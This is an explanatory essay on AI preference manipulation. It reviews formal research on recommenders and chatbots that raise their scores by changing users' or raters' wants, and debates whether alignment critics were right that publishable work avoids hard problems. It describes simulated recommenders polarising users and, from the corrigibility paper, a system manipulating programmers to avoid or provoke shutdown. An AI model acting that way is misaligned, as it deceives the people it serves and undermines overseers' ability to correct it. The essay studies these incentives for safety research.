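# Preference Manipulation by AI Systems and Whether Published Formal Work Faced the Problem

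## How an AI system can gain by changing what people want

In AI research, preference manipulation means an AI system raising its own score by changing what people want. The systems are mostly recommenders, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees, and assistants such as chatbots. Engineers tune both on people's reactions to them, such as clicks, viewing time and ratings. Those reactions depend on what people want, so a system can improve its score either by giving people what they already want or by changing what they want. Engineers usually intend only the first. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would wish, and it is awkward there because those wishes can change.

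Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give about the simplest case in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. In their example, developers score a recommender on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its score can rise either because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict.

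Suppose a user clicks on political videos half the time, at random. No predictor can expect to be right about that user more than half the time. If the user clicks nine times in ten after some months of being shown a particular selection of videos, a predictor that always guesses "click" will be right 90% of the time, even though nobody has improved it. Accuracy would also be 90% if the user came to click only one time in ten, because the predictor could always guess "no click". This kind of accuracy measures how predictable the user is, not whether the user enjoys the videos or is better off for them.

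Krueger and colleagues would regard it as a form of cheating for a news service's algorithm to change what readers want, because the algorithm would be changing the task instead of solving it as intended. The designers cared how the algorithm reached its goal, but they specified only the goal and never ruled this method out.

The worry had reached a wide public the year before, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. The algorithms that select content on social media typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. A platform can show a predictable user items that the user will probably click, and in Russell's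 account people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The consequences he listed ranged from the resurgence of fascism to the potential end of the European Union and NATO.

That passage makes two claims. The first, that the objective rewards changing the user, depends on how the objective works. The second is that algorithms on real platforms had already changed their users, with large political effects, and only evidence about people can settle it. Three years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

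### Rewards, policies and horizons

Even the claim about the objective holds only under certain conditions, the main one being how far ahead the system looks. This condition can be stated precisely in the standard terms of sequential decision-making.

A reward function is a rule that scores each step of a system's behaviour: one point for a click, say, and nothing otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model that ties these to a description of the world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

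E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The number H is the horizon, the count of steps that the objective takes into account.

For a recommender, an action is showing an item, and the state includes the user's history, moods and tastes. Mathematically, tastes are like any other part of the state that actions can change.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial. As Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed*, the algorithm moves from state to state, collects rewards, and updates either its estimate of how valuable each state is or the policy itself. Nobody has to program in a theory of persuasion. If showing certain videos early in the month tends to lead to more clicks later in the month, the estimates rise and the policy shows more of those videos. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *AI Alignment with Changing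 and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the way users' preferences change is part of the environment that a system must implicitly model to maximise its reward.

A toy calculation shows how the horizon, the number of steps over which clicks are counted, can change which videos are better to show the same user. Suppose the user clicks on type A videos with probability 0.5, whatever they have seen before. They click on type B videos with probability 0.3 at first, but 0.8 once they have seen one. With a horizon of one step, A is the better choice, with 0.5 expected clicks against 0.3. Over two steps, showing A twice yields 1.0 expected clicks and showing B twice yields 1.1. Over ten steps, the totals are 5.0 for A and 7.5 for B.

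A system that counts only the present step's reward is myopic. Many objectives multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, instead of cutting off sharply at H. Setting γ to 0 removes all later rewards, which is the form of myopia Krueger and colleagues use. A myopic system gains nothing from a change in the user that increases its reward only later.

Recommenders were traditionally myopic, meaning that they optimised for immediate engagement. Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning, and explain why some preferences would then be worth more to a system than others. There may be more content for one taste than for another, or a strong taste may produce more engagement than a weak one. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation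 from AI Systems*, one of the original motives for the trend was to reduce clickbait, which does well on the next click but badly afterwards. The longer horizon that discourages clickbait also allows slower kinds of influence. Myopic recommenders influence users too, since whatever they show will have some effect.

### Learning what people want

Clicks are easy to count, but nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "a helpful answer", so the makers of chatbots learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare the chatbot's answers. Engineers fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

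An AI system trained on human feedback can gain by influencing the people who give it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that an unhelpful answer can fool a rater into approving it, which gives the chatbot an incentive to deceive or manipulate. For instance, an authoritative tone may win approval for wrong information by changing what the rater believes. Krueger and colleagues had already pointed out that wherever human feedback enters training, a system could also improve its performance by altering people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

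In an assistance game, a human and a robot assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ determines the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is also the older name for them. The human observes θ, but the assistant starts with only a probability distribution over it and has to infer θ from what the human does.

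In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A total of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). The robot should therefore make only paperclips if θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

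A person with θ = 0.52 very slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each item, worth 1.00. But a robot that read this as a strong preference would then make ninety paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.04 and can steer the robot towards the output worth 50. The human and the robot receive the same reward, so both have a reason to want the robot to learn what the human is teaching.

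Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the true θ and not on anybody's rating. The assistant also cannot gain by changing θ, because θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a set of "static reward parameters", fixed at the start of the game. Nine years later, Laidlaw and colleagues kept θ fixed in an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ is the plan of the finished house. This seems harmless enough for a house plan over one session.

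People's wants are often unsettled. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues opens with the example of Alice, who has health trouble and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food, which raises the question of which request it should obey. In a second version, the assistant's makers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well, so the assistant learned to soothe her. Alice goes on eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

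### Influence, incentive, intention, manipulation

Did the assistant manipulate Alice? The question has several others folded into it.

Influence is the broadest term. It means only that the assistant affected what she wants, believes or feels, without implying that this was good or bad.

A training set-up creates an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the system's score, whether or not the system ever does it. A system may fail to act on the incentive because it has too little data or capacity, or because training stopped early or got stuck on a mediocre policy. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish the presence of an incentive from two further stages. The incentive is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves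 that way. In the click-prediction example, there is an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, but it may not be revealed to a myopic algorithm. Influence can also occur without an incentive, since a feed that picks its items at random will still affect its readers.

Intent is a narrower notion. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about machine minds or moral status. The concept is meant to separate a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that produces a manipulative message by accident, for example while trying random actions during training. They also report that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

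Manipulation is illegitimate influence, and people disagree about which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues distinguish it largely by covertness. When people know that someone is trying to change their minds, the influence is persuasion if they meaningfully assent and coercion if they do not. Manipulation is influence that they do not notice. It is unclear how much ignorance this definition should require, since a user may well know that a feed is personalised but not how it works. Manipulation does not require lying, because a true account of recent plane crashes can keep a traveller off a flight. Harm is also a poor test, since some nudges that bypass a person's judgement arguably leave that person better off.

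By these definitions, the assistant influenced Alice and had an incentive to do so. Whether it intended to depends on how its training shaped it, which the story doesn't cover. Whether it manipulated her depends on what she noticed, and perhaps on whether we go by her judgment before or after her preferences changed.

### Influence compared with what?

Two observations of Alice's wants can show that they changed. To attribute the change to the assistant, we have to compare it with a baseline, which is how her wants would have developed without the assistant.

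A recommender's influence is the difference between what a user watches and what the user would have watched without it. Carroll and colleagues reject comparing people with how they were at the start, because people change without anyone manipulating them and many of the changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Suppose politics grows from 20% to 40% of a user's viewing over a year. If it would have reached 35% anyway because of an election, the recommender accounts for 5 percentage points. If it would otherwise have fallen to 10%, the recommender accounts for 30. A recommender that keeps politics at 20% when it would have risen to 35% has also influenced the user, by 15 points, though the user looks unchanged.

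Carroll and colleagues (2024) define this formally in an extension of the MDP in which the person's reward function can change. Their baseline is an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their preferences might develop, compared with inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy does not influence the person, the objective does not require influence.

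Doing nothing is harder to define in practice than in theory. A feed has to show something, and the alternative to it could be items in date order, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses a random recommender to approximate doing nothing, and treats the changes users undergo under it as their "natural preference shifts". A different baseline could change the assessment of the same recommender.

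Forbidding all departures from the baseline would defeat the purpose of many systems. Teachers are supposed to change what their pupils believe, and people go to a therapist in order to change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of maths exercises. By design it has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not pursue that incentive. Students can also knowingly ask for this kind of influence. Krueger and colleagues caution that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences would obstruct changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

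The reward alone does not distinguish the good cases from the bad ones. A therapy chatbot that helps a client out of a destructive habit of thought and an assistant that talks Alice out of her concern for her health may both earn their reward by making the person more satisfied.

Since about 2020, researchers have published formal models of this problem at mainstream machine-learning conferences. Are these models a counterexample to the charge that publishable formal work avoids the hard problems of alignment?

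## The charge that publishable formal work left out the hard problems

The charge comes from people who share the field's aims. They think that future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, that research might prevent this, and that most alignment researchers are working on something else.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the harshest version of this charge in December 2024, when he called most of the field's work "streetlighting". The term comes from an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In Wentworth's view, researchers succeed in the field by working on easy problems rather than on "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival".

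His explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He gets some small results, so he continues and keeps his funding. Everyone can see that he has produced something, even though nobody can easily measure how much it has improved humanity's chances. If this happens across a field, researchers gather around problems that yield results, whether or not those problems matter.

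Wentworth thinks something similar happens in people's own thinking. Another newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could hide damage by tampering with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, so she returns to an easier problem and justifies the choice afterwards. This example is close to preference manipulation, since a chatbot's developers rely on raters much as Carol would rely on sensors, and a rater whom the chatbot has won over gives unreliable ratings.

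Wentworth puts much of the blame on recruitment through student clubs, because he thinks the hard problems need roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. His point about recruitment drew the objection that undergraduates made up only about a fifth of recent participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers.

Peer review fits Wentworth's explanation, though he doesn't include it. Reviewers can check a proof or an experiment, but they have no comparable way to check whether a problem is a bottleneck. A junior researcher who sympathised with Wentworth described a "paper grind" that keeps people publishing for longer than is good for their research. None of this is an objection to mathematics, and Wentworth himself saw the most promise at a conference on theory.

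He also assumed that streetlighting had won, and said he was not trying to persuade doubters. He allowed that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. His argument therefore explains how a field could go wrong but does not show that this one did. He writes about the field at large and does not discuss the papers on systems that influence people's preferences.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

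In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went through the field's proposals one at a time and judged them against a problem he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new domains but whatever had made it behave well does not. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

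Soares counted at least nine approaches that either assumed this problem away or tried to get round it. He judged about three lines of research that MIRI supported more favourably, along with one on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. One approach he criticized was a plan to train a second AI system to reveal what the first one knows. He thought it would work only if the first system gained its abilities slowly, through training, and described it as "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

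He did not think the problem was extraordinarily hard, but he predicted "death by problem not assailed". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, similarly wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he was not claiming any of the difficulties on his list were impossible to solve, only that the field was not on course to solve them in time.

Soares wrote most of his post as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. He used real quotations for Stuart Armstrong, whose project at the time included getting image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous pictures. Soares considered that work worth doing but shallow. The post does not cover Armstrong's work on reward learning that an agent cannot influence, which is much closer to preference manipulation, or any model of a recommender that changes its users.

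Soares worries more about technical problems than about changing human values. In *A central AI alignment problem*, the post before this one, he called the hard bits "much more technical than moral", meaning that it is harder to aim a powerful system at anything than to decide where to aim it. Even a perfect theory of acceptable influence would leave that problem unsolved. Manipulation still comes up when he considers training a system to be truthful, because the system would have to translate its own concepts into human ones, and somebody would have to decide which translations were manipulative.

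### Dai on corrupted values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, considers damage to human values a central danger. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists risks he has tried to make other people see, including both intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

Unintentional manipulation could come from a system that is trying to help. Image classifiers make absurd mistakes on pictures unlike those they were trained on, and people can search for pictures that cause such mistakes. Dai suspects that human values are also reliable only in fairly familiar situations. If so, an AI system searching for whatever a person would like most might find the equivalent of such a picture, such as an irresistible new addiction or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

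Intentional manipulation has a further advantage over any defence against it, because its success is easier to measure. The operators of a system trained to persuade can check whether the target now holds the desired view. To measure how well a system protects the target, someone must first be able to say how manipulation differs from useful information. Blocking all outside messages would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop the target from learning anything that might improve their values.

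When Dai asked why machine-learning safety researchers said so little about the problem, one replied that papers on it did feel harder to publish. This directly supports the charge, though it is one person's impression. The same researcher thought most colleagues would agree in private that the problem deserved attention.

Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) later gave a more general account of neglect. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with an unsolved problem they understand, so solving that problem may bring the release forward and leave less time for the problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value. He adds that problems illegible to leaders are probably illegible to researchers and funders too.

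One objection is that leaders do not wait for visible problems to be solved. A commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter thought Dai had understated the harm, because progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. RLHF creates an incentive to influence raters, which is one such illegible problem.

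Dai's argument partly favours formal papers. He considers making an obscure problem highly legible, which is not the same as making it publishable, almost as good as solving it. By that standard, a paper that clearly showed policymakers how a recommender benefits from changing its users would be valuable even if it offered no remedy.

### Manipulation in the critics' own formal work

MIRI researchers had included manipulation in a formal problem ten years before Dai's list. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) asks how to build an AI system that accepts correction. It defines a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. Such a system also tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when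 it builds new systems.

Most goals give a system a reason to break these rules. If the programmers replace its goal, it will stop pursuing the old one, which is bad by the standard of the old goal. The system can avoid this by persuading the programmers that nothing is wrong.

Soares and colleagues argue that a system penalized for manipulation would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition had missed. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

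They also reject the idea that being uncertain about its goal would be enough to make a system safe. Suppose a system must maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to learn what satisfies them. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. As with Alice's assistant, the satisfaction would be real, but the system would have produced it by changing the person.

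The paper then narrows the question to a shutdown button. The system acts, the programmers press the button or do not, and the system acts again. It receives its normal score if they do not press, and a fixed score c if they press and it shuts down. The difficulty is choosing c, as some invented numbers show.

| First action | Chance that the programmers press | Score if they do not press | Expected score |
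|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on normally | 50% | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Talk them out of pressing | 10% | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke them into pressing | 90% | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the system does best by talking the programmers out of pressing the shutdown button, even though the effort lowers its score by a point. If c is above 10.25, it does best by provoking them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds of this kind exist for such actions in general. In the simplest case, setting c to the best score available without a shutdown, which is 10 here, avoids both incentives.

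The best score available to a real system changes as it acts and learns. The paper therefore tries a correction that always makes the expected score the same whether or not someone presses the button. The system will no longer give up any score to change the chance of a press, but it now chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button.

In one example of what goes wrong, a coin toss is worth 10 to the system for heads and nothing for tails. If the system just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the system calculates the value of building the arm using only cases where the button stays unpressed, and those are now all heads, it gets 10 and builds the arm. Conversely, if the programmers tended to shut the system down after what it counts as good news, it would have an incentive "to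 modify the programmers to alter that tendency".

None of the designs in the paper met all its requirements, and the paper called the problem "wide-open". Philosophers have since disputed part of it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down, and argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is "not so serious" because a system that can reach its own button will press it. This deals with provocation, the bottom row of the table, but doesn't help with a recommender or an assistant that people want to keep running.

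The 2015 model concerns programmers rather than consumers and their tastes, and it represents them only by the probability that they press a button. It therefore does not distinguish between a system that changes the programmers' beliefs, one that changes their wishes and one that locks the door to keep them from the button. Soares and colleagues also note that an action can lower this probability without being manipulative. For example, if a system takes extra care to make its subsystems safe, the programmers may reasonably decide not to press the button.

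The critics clearly regarded manipulation as one of the hard problems, and they published a formal paper on it at a workshop of AAAI, a mainstream AI conference. They could therefore publish formal work without leaving manipulation out, at least at a workshop, though they did not solve the problem.

### The case for academic work

Defenders of academic research usually point first to its size. Suppose 200 people work full-time on alignment and 50,000 academics work on AI. If 2% of the academics' effort bears on alignment, and that effort is a fifth as useful as work aimed directly at the problem, academia still contributes as much as the 200 full-time people. Universities also have more senior researchers to train newcomers, and better access to governments.

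The answer depends heavily on the discount. If work done for other reasons is worth a fiftieth as much, rather than a fifth, the contribution falls to 20 people. Some alignment researchers think a steep discount is right, because the core problems need sustained attention from people who are trying to solve them. Even a large contribution could help only with the easier problems. For example, academics have good methods for proving that a program meets a specification, but nobody has written a specification for "does not manipulate people".

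A better argument for formal work is that it makes people commit to specific claims. Paul Christiano, whose research group had proposed the problem of eliciting what an AI system knows, made a version of this argument in a comment under Soares's post. He thought Soares's sense of the hard part had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning, and that talk of a sudden gain in capabilities was of little use until Soares described what such a gain would look like. Christiano's group writes down specific ways an AI system's abilities might extend beyond its training, such as through a model of cause and effect that still holds in new conditions. It then checks whether a proposed safety method would extend equally far, and adds any gap to its list of problems.

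Publication encourages the same habit, because authors have to state assumptions that others can attack. Anyone can object to the assumption of fixed preferences in assistance games, for instance. It is much harder to find the faulty step in someone's intuition about where the real difficulty lies. Bob's results might be precise, but precise work can still address the wrong problem.

### Three versions of the charge

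We have to look at the papers themselves to judge whether formal work on preference manipulation avoided the hard problems, because arguments about the field as a whole cannot show this. The charge could mean three different things about those papers.

The charge could mean that researchers never worked on the problem. Wentworth's account of selection and Dai's account of neglect both make this likely, but neither rules out exceptions. One serious paper would refute the claim that nobody had tried, but not the claim that the field as a whole had neglected the problem.

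A more careful critic could accept that the papers exist but say that they assume away the hard problems, as Soares said of other proposals. Checking this requires looking at what each model takes as given. If a model assumes that its designer already knows how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, or which parts of the person the system must leave alone, it may be assuming a solution to the hardest part of the problem.

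The charge could also be that the results hold for present-day systems but would fail for far more capable ones. Experiments on simulated users can do little to settle this, and Soares says his view does not predict much more advance warning than we already have. Theorems may do better, because a theorem about every optimal policy applies to a system however capable it is, provided that the system is pursuing the objective in the theorem. Soares fears that after the sharp left turn it would pursue a different objective.

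## The reply from simulated recommenders that learn to shift their users

Two papers about recommenders show that researchers have worked on preference manipulation. Krueger and colleagues studied which training methods lead a system to change its users when doing so would raise its score. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences, and a way to train recommenders to change those preferences less.

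Both papers came out before Wentworth and Dai made their versions of the charge, so neither group was answering it. But Krueger and colleagues did have the larger worry in mind, since they counted the incentives they studied among the emergent incentives to influence the world that are behind many fears about advanced AI.

### Hidden incentives

A recommender can change its inputs by changing who uses it or what its users like. A news site that runs inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and it may make those who stay want more such stories. Krueger and colleagues call the change in audience covariate shift and the change in tastes concept shift. Both are forms of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), but only concept shift changes what a person wants.

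Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) can be the whole purpose of a system, as it is in teaching or therapy. For example, a collision warning device works when drivers respond to the warning and avoid the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues thought it impractical to write a reward function that assigns the right value to every possible side effect.

They looked instead at the learning algorithm. An incentive is hidden from a learner if no amount of training would teach the learner to act on it. Engineers can hide an incentive to discourage a whole class of strategies, such as those that work by changing users' tastes, without listing each one. But they may not know that the incentive exists, or which feature of their training method hides it, so a routine change to the method could reveal it to the learner.

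### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built two unit tests, a programming term for small checks of a single property, to find out which changes do this. The tests are so simple that a learner can be expected to act on the incentive once it is revealed.

One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its reward at each step is as follows.

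| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 1/2 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next, regardless of what the learner did before or does next. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 a step, one that alternates averages −1/4, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation is therefore better over any long horizon, but a myopic learner should defect every time.

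In the unit test, cooperating means giving up some reward now for a more favourable world later, as a recommender might give up some clicks to make its users more predictable. A supposedly myopic learner that mostly cooperates therefore fails the test, even though cooperation usually sounds like the good outcome in this game.

The other test has the same structure but involves prediction. The learner must guess two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step instead of having variance σ². A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from it at the next step. This lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, but a learner meant only to predict the present numbers well should still guess zero.

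### How training can reveal the incentive

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), a method that trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, PBT overwrites the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. PBT is a kind of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learning inside it.

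With PBT, learners often failed, and they did so more often in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with short intervals, which give PBT more chances to copy it. The rewards had not changed, and each learner was still fully myopic.

In the prisoner's dilemma, PBT ranked learners only by their reward at the last step of each interval. A learner that has been cooperating for a while scores 0 at that step, while one that has been defecting scores −1/2. The cooperator scores higher because of its earlier cooperation, so PBT copies it, even though defecting at the last step would earn either learner more than cooperating.

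This can happen even if PBT is applied after every move. Krueger and colleagues imagine five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One starts to defect and scores 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy also scores 1/2, because the previous action in its environment was to cooperate, but the original defector scores −1/2. One step later, both defectors score −1/2 while the other three learners still score 0, so PBT begins to replace the defectors with cooperators.

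The learners' cooperation seemed to have two causes, a longer effective horizon and a correlation between a learner's present policy and its past actions, so the researchers tested each separately. They replaced population-based training (PBT) with an outer process that added up rewards over T steps. Learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1, which supports the longer-horizon explanation.

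To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action brings, with no outer process. They set the discount factor γ to 0 to make the learner myopic. If the previous action were equally likely to have been cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a Q-learner mostly repeats whichever action currently has the higher estimate, so its experience consists largely of defections that followed defections, which earn −1/2, and cooperations that followed cooperations, which earn 0. The two estimates can end up about equal, and the learner may go on cooperating most of the time.

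This happened in 10 of 30 runs, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20 runs the learner settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The failures persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. But they depended on a special start, in which the researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of a defection that had followed a defection and set its imagined previous action to cooperate. Without a start of this kind, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to think myopic Q-learning often goes wrong.

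The results with PBT are more worrying, because engineers might add an outer process like this simply to get better performance. A company could keep its recommender myopic for its users' sake and then undo that by changing how it tunes the recommender.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Under population-based training (PBT), cooperating also makes a learner less likely to survive, because it raises a competitor's score.

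Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners in most of the tests. But with ten learners and PBT after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperating.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also built a small model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article that user will click and puts that type in the top position. The user then clicks according to their interests.

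After each visit, users of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. They also become more interested in whatever type of article it was. This increase in interest imitates the illusory truth effect, a finding in psychology that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before.

The researchers ran the model 20 times with PBT and 20 times without it, using 20 learners in each run and the same random seeds. PBT selected learners for accuracy, the site's measure of success. It produced accurate recommenders sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

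A more accurate recommender might cause more change in its users only because it chooses articles better, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If so, weaker systems could pass a safety check that stronger systems trained the same way would fail. However, one toy model is weak evidence for a general rule.

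The result also depends on the settings. It held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. In the main runs, the rate for the audience was ten times the rate for interests. The simulation is therefore better evidence about sites that change who reads them than about sites that change what their readers want.

Context swapping failed here. PBT caused about as much change with swapping as without it, and in runs without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the audiences in the copies diverge, so a recommender that moves between them keeps meeting readers who need different recommendations. The method also assumes that the copies do not influence one another, which would be hard to ensure with real readers, who talk to each other.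 Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used the same news site to test a different remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, objected that population-based training of simple neural networks does not represent the reinforcement learning that current recommenders use. They simulated a site that recommends political content and trained its recommender by Q-learning, with rewards for long-term engagement. The recommender consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably. The incentive to influence users is more direct here than in the work of Krueger and colleagues, because the objective explicitly rewards future clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that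 their simulation, too, is much simpler in scale than a real platform.

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented this work as *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, a leading conference. Krueger and colleagues posted the longer paper as a preprint in September 2020. These papers show that machine-learning researchers were working on the problem, but a critic could still say that the main conferences would not publish such work. The paper by Carroll and colleagues is better evidence on that point because it appeared in the 2022 proceedings of ICML, another leading conference.

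### Predicting preferences from clicks

Krueger and colleagues asked how training gives rise to influence, while Carroll and colleagues asked what a company could do about it before releasing a new recommender. The company has past records of what users saw and clicked on, but it has never observed their preferences and has no records of how people behave with the new recommender.

The method first trains a neural network on the old records. The network takes in one user's history and produces a probability distribution over that user's preferences at the next step. A formula called the choice model then combines those preferences with the next list of items to predict what the user will click. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit users' actual clicks. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences tend to change after different lists of items.

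The choice model is what allows the network to infer preferences from clicks. It makes the probability of choosing an item x proportional to

(share of x in the list) × exp(β x·u),

where u stands for the user's preferences, x·u measures how well the item fits them, and β sets how consistently the user picks what fits. Suppose a list is 80% politics and 20% sport. A user who clicks on politics 80% of the time has shown no preference for it, since random clicking would give the same result. A user who clicks on each half the time has shown a strong preference for sport, because the exponential term for sport must be four times as large to make up for its smaller share.

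The company can then test the new recommender on the network. The recommender picks a list for a user, the network predicts the user's choice, and the program draws a click at random from that prediction. The program adds the list and the click to the user's history, then repeats these steps. Averaging many such simulated futures shows where the user's preferences would probably go.

An older recommender may have already shifted existing users' preferences, so predicting only future changes could miss some of the damage. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimated users' initial preferences from their later clicks, then predicted how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender. These predictions were generally somewhat less accurate than the forward-looking ones, partly because they depend on an earlier estimate.

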